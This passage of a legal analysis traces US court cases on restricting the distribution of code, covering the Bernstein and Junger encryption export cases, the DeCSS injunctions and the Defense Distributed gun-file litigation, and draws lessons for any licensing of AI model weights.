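A court can uphold even a prior restraint if the law contains adequate safeguards. Fletcher relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship. Under *Freedman*, officials must decide within a short fixed period, the applicant must be able to get a prompt court ruling, and the censor must go to court to justify a refusal. The encryption rules lacked the first two safeguards, so Fletcher did not need to consider the third. The government could also have argued that publication would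 do direct and immediate harm to national security, but did not.

Fletcher's holding was narrow, as she said herself. She expressed no view on object code and said that much software is surely not expressive. Her reasoning also leaves room for a better-designed licence. If Congress wrote specific grounds for refusal, set a firm deadline and let courts review every denial, it would remove two of the three defects she identified. The third, the burden on scientific expression, might not be enough to invalidate the law.

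In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson argued that most people who obtain encryption source code want to use it, not discuss it. He therefore thought exporting it was ordinarily conduct rather than speech, and that Bernstein could not have the whole scheme struck down merely because some academics used code to communicate. Nelson would still have let Bernstein argue that the rules were unconstitutional as applied to his own work. Judge Myron Bright, who joined Fletcher, acknowledged that Nelson had a point about the code's function and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

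The decision never took effect. The Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999) announced in June that the export rules remained in full force while the court considered the government's request for a rehearing. In September the court's judges voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew the opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*. The government changed the rules before the rehearing could take place, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel.

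Bernstein continued his lawsuit, arguing that the new rules were still too burdensome. In October 2002 the government told the court that it would not enforce several parts of them, according to a Bernstein press release that McCullagh (2002) circulated in *DOJ says Bernstein encryption case is moot, should be dismissed*. Patel ruled for the government in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake in the dispute (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*). Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, writes that the State Department settled with Bernstein, but this court history shows otherwise.

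Rozenshtein is right that the withdrawn opinion has been influential even though it has no legal force. Judges may still borrow its reasoning, and Judge Krause called it illuminating in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* in 2026.

### Junger and the protection of source code

Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In July 1997 the Commerce Department told him that four of the five programs he had submitted were subject to its export controls. It also ruled that he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but that an electronic version would need one if it contained controlled software.

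A district judge rejected Junger's challenge, reasoning that encryption source code is mainly functional. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, reversed the decision on 4 April 2000. Martin (2000), in *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce*, compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. The court therefore held that the First Amendment protects source code, and that courts should consider the code's practical function when deciding how far the government may regulate it.

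Martin chose the same test as Richey, intermediate scrutiny, but described it more strictly. The government would have to show that the harm was real and that the regulation would reduce it "in a direct and material way". Under that test, Karn's evidence that the same code was already abroad would matter a great deal. If foreigners could download an identical program from a server in Norway, the government would have to explain what it gained by stopping Junger from posting his.

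The court did not apply the test. The government had changed the rules in January, after oral argument, so the judges told the district court to consider first whether Junger could challenge the new ones. The decision is binding in the Sixth Circuit on whether source code is protected speech, but it did not strike down any export control.

### What foreigners could already get

Karn's claim about foreign supply was well founded. In June 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them used strong algorithms. Seventeen years later Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar counted 865 products from 55 countries, including the United States, of which 546 were foreign.

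The 1999 survey shows that foreign buyers could get strong encryption from suppliers outside the United States. It does not show how many people bought these products or what they would have used if American companies had been free to export. Some foreign firms may even have gained their customers because of the controls. The 2016 survey came long after the rules had changed, so it is weak evidence of their effect in the 1990s. It is better evidence on whether a new American restriction could keep determined users from getting encryption when so many products come from other countries.

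The controls could still have worked on people who never looked for strong encryption. Most foreigners used whatever encryption came with their software, and many American companies gave them deliberately weakened versions. An intelligence agency benefits if millions of people use weak encryption by default, even when a careful spy can download PGP. So the surveys undermine the claim that the controls kept foreigners from getting strong encryption, but they do not prove that the controls had no effect.

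### The 2000 rule and the rule today

On 16 September 1999, two weeks before the Ninth Circuit withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion, the White House announced that it would relax the controls. The new regulations took effect on 14 January 2000 and let people post encryption source code publicly without a licence, as long as they sent the government a copy or the web address by the time they posted it. Most other encryption software in electronic form still needed a licence unless another exception applied.

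The regulations still forbade knowingly sending the code to a short list of embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea. But posting it on a public website did not, by itself, count as knowingly sending it there. The government had in effect stopped requiring publishers to keep public source code out of particular countries.

Today the rule is looser still. The Export Administration Regulations do not cover publicly available encryption source code or the object code compiled from it. Since 2021, a publisher has had to notify the Commerce Department and the NSA only if the code uses "non-standard cryptography", which roughly means methods that no recognised standards body has adopted and nobody has published.

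### Did the courts defeat the controls?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which backed Bernstein, announced in its *Press Releases* (1999) that the Ninth Circuit had ruled the export controls unconstitutional, which was true at the time. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, the group later credited the case with establishing code as speech and changing the export regulations. The credit for establishing code as speech fits *Junger* better, since that is the appellate decision that still stands. Whether *Bernstein* changed the regulations is harder to assess, because it depends on why the government acted.

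The timing gives it some support. The government had lost twice before Patel and once before the Ninth Circuit, and it relaxed the rules while a further hearing before a larger panel was pending. A defeat there would have been binding across the western states, including California, where much of the software industry is based. By changing the rules first, the government avoided that risk. LinuxSecurity's *Impact of Bernstein Cryptography Case Dismissal on Software Rights* carried the complaint that officials habitually promised not to enforce a restriction on publishing software, then asked the court to dismiss the case as moot.

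But the government had other reasons to give way. American companies were losing sales to the foreign products that Hoffman had counted, and the National Association of Manufacturers joined the American Civil Liberties Union and Human Rights Watch in a brief in Bernstein's case. By 1999 more than half the members of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to lift most of the controls. PGP had also shown that a program could leave the country without permission. Any of these pressures might have led to change without the lawsuits, although perhaps later or on worse terms for people who publish source code.

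Ian Grigg, whom Muffett quotes in *The PGPi scanning project*, calls the change a "tactical withdrawal" from a position the government could no longer hold. That description fits the evidence better than "a defeat in court" does, because the government stopped requiring licences for public source code, where it was weakest legally and practically, but kept rules for much of the rest.

The encryption cases therefore leave open the main legal question for AI, whether a government can require a licence for every release of model weights. The government could not cite *Karn* as binding authority, nor could its opponents cite *Bernstein*. Fletcher's objections would still be the obvious response to vague criteria, unlimited delay or a bar on judicial review, but the publisher would first have to persuade a court that releasing weights is expression.

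## Can a court recall a program that has already been copied? The DeCSS cases

Unlike the encryption rules, which applied before publication, court orders usually come when other people already have copies. In January 2000, one day apart, judges in New York and California ordered website owners to stop posting DeCSS, a program that unlocked the films on DVDs. Neither order got the program off the internet. Appeal judges nevertheless upheld the New York order but eventually threw out the California one, mainly because it protected a trade secret rather than copyright.

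### What DeCSS did and how it spread

Film studios began selling DVDs in the United States in 1997 and protected the films with the Content Scramble System (CSS), encryption that only a licensed player could undo. Each player manufacturer received one or more secret keys and promised to keep them confidential. Every protected disc contained all 400 keys, according to *DVD Copy Control Association v. Andrew Bunner*, an opinion from the California litigation (Premo, 2001). Anyone who learned one key could therefore unlock almost any film on sale.

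In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a fifteen-year-old in Norway, and two collaborators he knew only by online pseudonyms reverse-engineered a licensed software player and recovered its key and the CSS method. They used these to write DeCSS, which saved an unscrambled copy of a film on the user's hard drive. Johansen testified that he wanted to watch DVDs on computers running Linux, a free operating system that had no licensed player at the time. He said DeCSS ran only on Windows because Linux could not yet read the DVD file system.

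In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes*, Judge Lewis Kaplan (2000) describes a test by the studios' expert, who unlocked *Sleepless in Seattle* in 20 to 45 minutes. The expert then compressed the film to fit on a CD and spent 10 to 20 hours matching the sound to the picture. The studios conceded that they had no direct evidence that anyone had used DeCSS to unlock a film and then sent it over the internet. Kaplan still found that the program had harmed them. He reasoned that if a newspaper prints the combination of a bank vault, the bank has to change the lock even if no thief tries the combination.

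DeCSS spread quickly because people were waiting for it. In July 1999 a commenter on Slashdot, a news site for programmers, urged others to download code for unlocking DVDs and spread it widely, even if it later proved illegal to use. Johansen's program appeared in object code on 6 October, and the source code followed about three weeks later. According to the California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), the film industry's lawyers sent 66 letters in November demanding that websites and their hosts remove the program or links to it. About 25 of the 66 sites came down. DeCSS disappeared from Johansen's site around 8 November, but a link to it was back there about a month later.

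In late December the DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), the industry body that licensed CSS, told a California judge that it had found at least 118 web pages, in 11 American states and 11 countries, that had posted or linked to the program. About 93 of them still did. The appeal judges later wrote that hundreds of sites had posted it by then, so the association had probably missed many. None of these figures measures how many people had downloaded the program.

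The lawsuit sped up the copying. Programmers handed out diskettes of the code at the courthouse, printed parts of it on T-shirts and held contests for the best ways to spread it.

### The New York order

Eric Corley published *2600: The Hacker Quarterly*, a magazine about weaknesses in computer security. In November 1999 he posted DeCSS on its website, at the end of an article about how people had cracked CSS. He later testified that leaving the code out would have been like running a story about a picture without printing the picture.

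Eight film studios sued Corley in January 2000 under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. The act forbids offering the public technology designed mainly to get around controls on access to copyrighted works. The studios therefore did not have to show that Corley or any of his readers had copied a film.

Kaplan issued a temporary order on 20 January, and Corley took the program down. But he kept a list of links to other sites that offered it and asked people around the world to post more copies. By July the list had grown to nearly 500 links. After a six-day trial, Kaplan made the order permanent in August and extended it to linking.

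Corley argued that the government could not ban code because code is speech. Kaplan agreed that code is speech, even object code. But Congress had banned programs like DeCSS because of what they do to a DVD, not because of anything a programmer might learn by reading them. Kaplan therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, as the judges in *Junger* had proposed four months earlier, and held that the law met that standard.

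On appeal, Corley's lawyers compared DeCSS to a recipe, which is speech even though it tells a cook what to do. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected the comparison and upheld the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Eric Corley* (2001). The judges reasoned that a recipe produces nothing until a cook understands it and decides to follow it, whereas a computer can carry out a program after a single click. They instead compared DeCSS to a skeleton key with a slogan on it. A government may ban such keys because they open jail cells, even if some of them carry slogans.

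Kaplan also argued that Congress had good reason to ban the distribution of programs like DeCSS as well as their use, even though such a program harms nobody until someone chooses to use it. He drew a comparison from epidemiology. If people fall ill from a poisoned well, closing the well ends the outbreak. If the disease is contagious, finding the first source accomplishes little, because each patient can infect others. Pirated books used to resemble the well, since a publisher could trace the copies back to a printing press and shut it down. DeCSS resembled the contagion because everyone who received it could pass on a perfect copy, and the studios could rarely trace who had used it.

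Kaplan assumed that his order was a prior restraint but issued it anyway, partly because Corley, unlike applicants for encryption licences, had received a full trial.

### Links to sites abroad

The ban on links matters most for territorial control. Kaplan acknowledged that the ban would add little against American sites, because the studios could sue those directly. Foreign sites might be beyond the reach of American law, but a judge in New York could still stop a New York publisher from linking to them.

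Kaplan worried that people would stop linking if they were liable for everything on the sites they linked to. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the person responsible for a link knew that the linked site held the program, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and kept the link in order to spread it. Corley met all three conditions because he had checked the sites and advertised them as places to get DeCSS. An ordinary search engine that listed the same pages would probably not have met the third condition.

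The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the ban on links without deciding whether such a strict test was necessary. It acknowledged that the ban also kept Corley from linking to lawful material on the same sites, but noted that the sites' owners could solve that problem by deleting DeCSS.

### The argument that an order was futile

Corley's side argued that an order would come too late because copies of the program were already available elsewhere. Kaplan admitted that this possibility had troubled him. But he reasoned that if copies elsewhere were a defence, anyone who feared a lawsuit would have reason to get other people to post the file too, as Corley had in fact urged them to do.

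Kaplan also thought a court should judge the defendant's own conduct. Someone who threatens to burn a pasture cannot defend himself by pointing to a wildfire heading toward it. Each day that Corley's popular site offered DeCSS, someone who did not yet have the program might get it there. The studios could not simply claim damages instead, because the DMCA allowed up to $2,500 for each offer of the program, and it was hard to say what counted as one offer when anyone in the world could open the page.

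These are good reasons to hold Corley responsible, but they give little reason to expect the order to contain the program. By Kaplan's own account of contagion, removing one source accomplishes little. He could still uphold the law because the test he applied required only that the ban serve the government's interest better than no ban would. The ban could pass if it kept DeCSS from a few of Corley's less persistent readers. Corley's objection would have been harder to dismiss under the stricter version of the test in *Junger*.

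The appeal judges were more open about the drawbacks. They wrote that they had to choose between "two unattractive alternatives": restricting some communication or tolerating some unlawful decryption. They considered this a choice for Congress, which had made it by passing the DMCA.

### The California case and the lost secret

The DVD CCA relied on trade-secret law instead. In December 1999 it sued Andrew Bunner, a part-time Linux user who had posted DeCSS, along with the operators of every other offending site it could identify. California law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. People who publish a trade secret can be liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone had obtained it improperly.

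On 21 January 2000 Judge William Elfving ordered the defendants to stop posting the program. He refused to ban links, which he considered indispensable to the internet. He also refused to treat the secret as lost merely because it was online, because doing so would encourage people who stole secrets to post them as quickly and widely as possible. He foresaw that people in other jurisdictions might ignore the order, but he did not see that as a reason to withhold it.

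Bunner appealed. In November 2001 Premo, writing for the Court of Appeal, struck down the order as a prior restraint on speech, regardless of whether the trade-secret claim had merit. Four weeks later, the New York appeal judges declined to follow this reasoning.

It did not survive in California either. In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court held that such an order could be constitutional because it protected the association's property and had nothing to do with disagreement with Bunner's message. But the court only assumed that the association was likely to win its trade-secret claim, and it called its decision "quite limited", according to a summary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2003). Justice Moreno agreed that the First Amendment does not rule out all orders of this kind, but would have ended the case there in Bunner's favour.

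The majority instead sent the case back so that the lower court could check the assumption. The association then moved to drop its suit and asked the judges to dismiss the appeal as moot, much as the government had done with Bernstein. The judges refused because the same question could arise again. In February 2004 the California Court of Appeal reversed Elfving's order, this time on the facts. The association had no evidence of when Bunner first posted DeCSS, or that CSS was still a secret at that point. By early November 1999, online magazines were reporting that readers could download the program for free.

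The judges accepted that information posted online can remain secret if the page is obscure or disappears quickly, because the people who could profit from it may never learn of it. But DeCSS had reached an eager worldwide audience, so forbidding Bunner to disclose it would have restricted his speech with "no secret left to protect". The judges ruled only on the temporary order and the evidence so far, and left the final decision about the secret to a trial. They also accepted that someone who steals a secret and then publishes it may still have to pay damages.

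### Why mass copying helped one claim and defeated the other

Kaplan and the California judges quoted the same remark from a 1995 ruling, in which the judge was troubled that any internet user could destroy valuable intellectual property by posting it. Kaplan treated that concern as a reason to grant an order. The California judges shared it but concluded that trade-secret law could not make public information secret again.

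The cases differed because the studios' rights did not depend on how few people had DeCSS. The studios still owned their films after the program had reached hundreds of sites. Each new posting was another breach of the DMCA, and the studios could show more harm as the program spread. The association's claim rested on a trade secret, which lasts only as long as few people know it, so each posting weakened the claim. The people who handed out diskettes to protest the order were therefore also helping to destroy its legal basis.

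A company whose unreleased model weights were leaked would have to get to court before the copies multiplied. The DVD CCA was in much the same position, and it sued nearly twelve weeks after DeCSS first appeared. A company that publishes its own weights has no secret left to protect, so it would need another ground, such as its licence terms, to object to a mirror. A government that wanted to restrict published weights would do better with a law like the DMCA, which makes each act of distribution unlawful, however many came before it.

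### A poster outside California

The association also sued Matthew Pavlovich, who had founded a project to improve DVD support on Linux. He had allegedly posted DeCSS while a student in Indiana, and he later lived in Texas. As the California Supreme Court (2002) recounts, the lower court thought California could hear the case because Pavlovich knew the posting would harm industries there. It considered a person who posts something online to be in effect present wherever the internet reaches.

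The justices disagreed by four votes to three. Brown (2002), writing for the majority in *Pavlovich v. Superior Court (DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc.)*, held that posting the code did not by itself give California courts power over Pavlovich. A FindLaw commentary pointed out that the association would have to sue in Texas or Indiana instead.

The lower court's rule would have let courts in any state with an injured industry summon anyone who had posted a file, wherever that person lived. Brown's rule makes recall slow and expensive. The association might have had to sue many posters where they lived, and its own list covered 11 states and 11 countries. By the time it had won in all of them, new copies would almost certainly have appeared elsewhere.

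### Norway and Finland

Foreign courts might not agree that anyone had broken the law. Norway did not yet have a ban like the DMCA's, so prosecutors charged Johansen under a provision against breaking into protected data. The Oslo District Court acquitted him on 7 January 2003, and an appeals court acquitted him again on 22 December. The judges reasoned that people who have bought a DVD are entitled to the film on it, and that unlocking the film with an unlicensed program does not count as breaking into protected data.

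The parties in California had already argued about Norwegian law. According to Premo, Bunner maintained that Norwegian law let people take software apart to make it work with other systems, even if the licence forbade this. The association's expert disagreed, and Elfving declined to settle the matter. The association also argued that it only had to show that Johansen's methods were improper by California's standards, which made Norwegian law irrelevant.

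The Finnish dispute was about the word "effective" in European Union rules, which require member states to protect technological measures against circumvention only if those measures are effective. In May 2007 the Helsinki District Court acquitted defendants who had published a program for unlocking DVDs. It reasoned that CSS was no longer effective because consumers could easily get dozens of such programs for free. The Helsinki Court of Appeal overturned that ruling in 2008.

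Kaplan had rejected a similar argument in 2000, when Corley's lawyers said that CSS was too weak a cipher to control access "effectively". He replied that, under the American statute, a measure qualifies if it controls access in its ordinary operation. He added that if a measure lost its legal protection once someone broke it, the law would protect only measures that did not need protection. The Helsinki district judges had in effect let mass copying defeat a copyright-type claim, as it defeats a trade-secret claim. If their ruling had stood, it would have rewarded people for spreading such tools quickly.

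### What the orders achieved

The New York order was effective against the people it named. Corley removed the program, and two other defendants settled by agreeing to court orders against them. In California, the lawsuit seems to have led some defendants to remove the program before there was an order. Bunner told the association's lawyer that he would take his site down as soon as he received the complaint. By mid-January he and some other defendants appeared to have removed the file, although the lawyer could not tell whether they had just moved it. Others refused to take it down.

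DeCSS seems to have become only slightly harder for an ordinary person to find. Between January and August 2000, visitors to Corley's site had to follow a link to another site instead of downloading the program directly. The later ban covered those links too, but the New York appeal judges noted in their November 2001 ruling that the program was still widely available.

Kaplan had hoped his decision would deter others. The growth of Corley's list after the first order suggests that the order instead provoked some people to post copies, though part of the growth may reflect his efforts to collect links. To judge MacCarthy's claim that driving a file into obscure places is worth the effort, one would need to know how many people looked for DeCSS and gave up, which the court records do not show.

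## Can one state keep files out of its own territory? The gun-file cases

In the gun-file cases, governments tried to keep designs for printable guns away from particular people, whereas companies brought the DeCSS cases to protect their property. The State Department wanted to stop foreigners from getting the designs, and New Jersey later wanted to stop its own residents. New Jersey's law is still in force. In February 2026 a federal appeals court rejected a challenge to it but did not decide whether the law violates freedom of speech, because the publisher had said too little about what its files were.

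### The State Department's letter

From late 2012 Defense Distributed, a Texas group that wants everyone to have access to guns, posted designs online for anyone to download, including a rifle magazine, two receivers and the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made largely of plastic. A rifle's lower receiver holds the other parts together and is the only part that federal law treats as a firearm. It normally carries the serial number, and a buyer may need a background check. Anyone who makes one at home can buy the remaining parts anonymously and assemble a rifle that the police cannot trace. Federal law let Americans do this for their own use (Davis 2016, *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*).

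On 8 May 2013 the State Department told the group to take the files down. It reasoned that the designs might be technical data about weapons on the Munitions List, which had once covered encryption software too. The department considered it an export to post such data where foreigners could download it, and the group had not asked for permission to export. Judge Edith Jones, who later dissented from Davis's opinion, wrote that in nearly forty years of these controls the department had never taken action against anyone for posting files on the internet.

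Defense Distributed complied. By then, according to Jones, people had downloaded the files "hundreds of thousands of times", though she does not say who counted the downloads. Others had posted copies on sites such as The Pirate Bay, where anyone could still get them in September 2016.

The group asked the department which of its files the law covered. The regulations called for a preliminary answer within ten working days, but the department took nearly two years to rule. Lawfare reports that the department decided the law covered six of the original files and several new ones.

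### Why the Fifth Circuit kept the files offline

In 2015 Defense Distributed sued. Like Bernstein, it argued that having to ask permission before publishing was a prior restraint. It asked for a preliminary injunction that would let it publish while the case continued. A Texas district judge refused, and in September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld the refusal two to one.

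Davis, writing for the majority, asked what each side would lose if a temporary order turned out to be wrong. If the judges kept the files offline and Defense Distributed eventually won, it would have lost its right to publish for a few years. If they allowed publication and the government eventually won, the files "would remain online essentially forever" on foreign sites, so a temporary injunction allowing publication would in effect be permanent.

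Defense Distributed replied that its files were already on The Pirate Bay. Davis answered that the group also planned to release new files that had not yet spread, including instructions for cutting a metal rifle receiver on a small milling machine it sold.

Mass copying had defeated the trade-secret claim over DeCSS, but Davis treated the likelihood of mass copying as a reason to prevent publication. His argument is persuasive for the unreleased files but does little to justify keeping the old ones off the group's website. It could also apply to almost anything that people want to copy. If a government can point to a serious enough danger, it can keep a file offline for years before any judge decides whether the restriction is lawful. Davis took no position on whether this restriction was lawful, whether the files were speech, or whether posting them was an export.

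Jones thought the majority should have considered these points. She argued that exporting something ordinarily means shipping it to another country, not publishing it at home. The regulations exempted information in the public domain, such as books in libraries, and she found it absurd to leave the internet out of that exemption. She also thought the department was restricting speech because of its subject, since it did not restrict designs for jewellery or kitchen supplies. She would therefore have applied strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. In her view, a rule that made Americans get approval before posting technical information about firearms, just because a foreigner might see it, was much too broad. Officials could also refuse a licence whenever they thought it "advisable", and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Fletcher had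 objected to similar features of the encryption rules.

The government said that the files let people make a gun "at the push of a button". Jones disagreed and considered them much like blueprints. A computer-aided design (CAD) file describes a shape. To print it, someone needs other software to turn the shape into printer movements, and some parts of the Liberator then had to be treated with acetone.

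Davis wrote in a footnote that Defense Distributed's publication would certainly be legal if the group could limit it to United States citizens. The restriction was aimed only at foreigners, but it also kept Americans from getting the files from the group's website. In March 2017, the full court declined to rehear the case.

### The settlement and the states' lawsuits

The federal government then reversed its position. In April 2018 it was still arguing that printed weapons posed unique threats to world peace and national security, according to the Duke Center for Firearms Law's *Litigation Highlight State of Washington v. United States Department of State* (2019). Later that month it agreed to a settlement under which it would take certain gun files off the Munitions List, suspend the restriction while it wrote the new rule, and send Defense Distributed a letter approving the files for unlimited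 distribution. The settlement became public on 10 July, the day after the public comment period on the new rule ended, and the government sent the letter on 27 July.

Eight states, led by Washington, and the District of Columbia sued the federal government in Seattle. The government argued that a change in export rules could not harm them at home. A judge there called this argument "so myopic and restrictive as to be unreasonable", as the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Granting in Part Plaintiff States' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020) recounts. People in Seattle can download a file from a public website as easily as people abroad can. In November 2019 the court found that the government had acted arbitrarily and not followed the proper procedure when it suspended the restriction.

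In January 2020 the government tried again, with final rules to move jurisdiction over the files from the State Department to the Commerce Department. Commerce would control some of the files that people post online. This time 22 states and the District of Columbia sued. The Washington State Office of the Attorney General argued that loopholes in Commerce's regulations would leave the department without any meaningful power over printed guns. On 6 March the Seattle court blocked the transfer of the gun files.

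The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction in April 2021 without deciding whether the new rules were sensible. In 1989 Congress had barred courts from reviewing the government's decisions to designate items as defence articles. Nelson (2021), in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State*, read this bar as also covering decisions to remove that designation. Congress had also exempted the Commerce Department's export controls from the law under which the states were suing. Judge Robert Whaley dissented because he thought this let the new system escape proper oversight. The injunction remained in effect until 26 May, according to the Federal Register (2021).

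For much of this time, states that wanted to keep gun files from their residents relied on a federal rule against giving the files to foreigners. Without that rule, they needed their own laws.

### New Jersey's letter and its law

In July 2018, as the federal settlement was taking effect, New Jersey's attorney general sent Defense Distributed a letter ordering it to stop publishing gun files "for use by New Jersey residents" by 1 August or face a lawsuit. The letter relied on general state laws about negligence and public nuisance. Blackman and Flores (2026), who represent the company, say in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the attorney general also urged the company's internet service providers to drop it.

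By 31 July, visitors from every state had lost access to the files on the website. The letter may not have been the only reason, since the Seattle lawsuit began at about the same time. From August to November the company instead took orders online and mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards. A seller needs an address to mail a drive, but the owner of a public download page does not know where each visitor lives.

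In November New Jersey passed its law against distributing gun-printing files to unlicensed people in the state. It covers digital instructions that may be used to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The law defines "distribute" broadly to include giving, sharing, advertising and making a file available on the internet, whether or not the distributor earns anything. It also makes it a crime to print a gun without a licence. Blackman and Flores say that when the governor signed the law, the attorney general named Cody Wilson, who runs Defense Distributed, and warned, "we will come after you".

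A publisher in Texas with an open download page can check where visitors are, withdraw the file for everyone, or ignore New Jersey's law and risk enforcement. Defense Distributed has taken the first approach since 2020, and it turns away unlicensed people who live in New Jersey or are there at the time.

### The dispute over where to hear the case

Defense Distributed sued New Jersey's attorney general in Texas in July 2018. The judge dismissed the case because he thought a Texas court had no power over a New Jersey official. The Fifth Circuit reversed that decision in August 2020 because the attorney general had deliberately aimed his enforcement efforts at Texas. The ruling complements *Pavlovich*, under which posting a file does not by itself bring someone before a distant court. An official who threatens a publisher in another state, however, may have to answer to the courts there.

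In April 2021 the Texas judge transferred the claims against the attorney general to New Jersey. Defense Distributed appealed the next day but did not ask to pause the transfer, so the New Jersey court took over the case. A year later the Fifth Circuit ruled 2–1 that the transfer had been a mistake. It could no longer order the case back, so it told the Texas judge to ask the New Jersey court to return it.

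The New Jersey court refused to give up the case in July 2022, October 2022 and June 2023. In between, the Fifth Circuit conceded that it had made its request and "can do no more". The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, later upheld the refusals. Judge Krause reasoned that courtesy between courts may be persuasive but is not binding, and that New Jersey had good reasons to keep a case about its own gun law.

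The location of the lawsuit mattered because it determined which appeals court would decide whether gun files are speech. The company waited more than seven and a half years after the attorney general's letter for an appeals court to rule on its claim, and then lost because of how its lawyers had written the complaint.

### What the Third Circuit decided

On 12 February 2026 three judges of the Third Circuit unanimously rejected Defense Distributed's argument that all computer code is protected speech. Krause agreed with earlier courts that the First Amendment can cover code, but she held that anyone who invokes it must show that the particular use of the code expresses or communicates ideas. The First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent.

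A court first decides whether the First Amendment covers a file. The state has to justify a restriction under that amendment only if the file is covered, and even then the state may win. The judges in *Junger* had treated source code as speech and left its practical function for the justification stage, whereas Krause considers function when deciding coverage.

Krause objected to *Junger*'s comparison of source code to a musical score. She reasoned that composing and playing music are always expressive, while code can make a machine do something that expresses nothing. She also argued that conduct doesn't become speech merely because someone could learn from it, and borrowed the legal scholar Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is a very instructive way to teach bank robbery. She cited decisions that treat aeronautical charts as products, even though people read them for information.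 That comparison suggests that a gun file can convey technical information to a human reader and still fall outside the First Amendment.

Krause told courts to consider the following in each case:

- the technical nature of the code, for example whether it is source code or object code
- how the people who write or receive it use it
- who is communicating through it, and whether the recipient is a person or a machine
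- whether its purpose is to perform a function, express an idea, or both
- what it communicates, if anything

Under this approach, the same file could be covered in one setting and not in another. An engineer who posts a pistol design with notes on why earlier versions cracked, and asks other engineers for criticism, has a fairly good claim to be communicating ideas. A shop that sends the same design to a customer who prints it without looking at it has a much weaker claim.

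The court did not apply the test to Defense Distributed's files, because the complaint did not describe them well enough. It listed formats such as .stl and .igs but did not specify which were design files and which were ready for a printer. Some of the files were clearly outside New Jersey's law, such as a text file about the National Firearms Act. For the others, the company alleged only that they expressed "technical, scientific, artistic, and political matter". Krause considered this a bare assertion. The trial judge had told the company what facts he needed and offered it a chance to add them, but it declined, so the dismissal was final.

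The court therefore did not hold that all gun files are unprotected, and it noted that design files may not fit neatly into the categories of source code and object code. It rejected the claim that New Jersey's law was too vague to obey, but it did not decide whether the law would survive intermediate scrutiny, was a prior restraint, or covered too much speech. It refused to consider a Second Amendment claim because nobody in the case had said the law stopped them from printing a gun.

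### What each side says about the decision

The court left open whether the Constitution bars states from regulating the distribution of gun files, and a publisher with a better complaint could still argue that it does. Everytown Law therefore overstated the ruling when it announced that the court had found no constitutional barrier. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) blames the dismissal largely on "legal technicalities" and perceived gaps in the facts. The foundation, which sued alongside Defense Distributed, is right that the main question is still open, but the new test is more than a technicality, because publishers now have to show that their code is expressive before the state has to defend its law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a commentary in Richmond's law and technology journal, calls it "a new test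 and a new obstacle".

Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of winning First Amendment protection for code. This is true in the Third Circuit's three states, because that court had never before said that code could be speech. In the Sixth Circuit, where *Junger* applies, programmers already had more protection than Krause offers.

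The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, and in August Defense Distributed and the foundation asked the Supreme Court to review it. In their petition, No. 26-184, they ask whether the New Jersey court could keep the case after the Fifth Circuit had ruled the transfer unlawful. They also ask whether the First Amendment covers all code that communicates something or only code that also meets further conditions.

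On the speech question, Blackman and Flores argue that Krause considers function too early. Threats and incitement also have practical effects, but the Supreme Court treats them as speech and then asks when a government may punish them. They also say that a design file does nothing by itself and needs software, materials and human judgement before it becomes a gun. They warn that under Krause's test, someone with an unfamiliar technology may need expert-level detail just to start a lawsuit.

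Krause expressly rejected the reasoning in *Junger*, so the two decisions do conflict. But *Junger* was about source code that a professor wanted to show to students, and the court did not address how to treat a file that describes shapes. The company also refused to describe its files, which makes this a worse case for settling the question than its lawyers suggest. If the Supreme Court took the case and preferred Krause's test, it would still know very little about the files.

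New Jersey at first chose not to respond to the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court then asked for a response, and the state filed its brief opposing the petition on 25 November 2026. The Court had taken no further action by 2 December, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026). The Court usually asks for a response before it agrees to hear a case, but it turns down most petitions even after asking for one.

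Delaware, California and Washington all have gun-file laws. The Third Circuit's decision is binding in Delaware. California and Washington are in the Ninth Circuit, where the only appellate opinion on whether code is speech in this sense is *Bernstein*, which was withdrawn.

### California's suit against publishers in Florida

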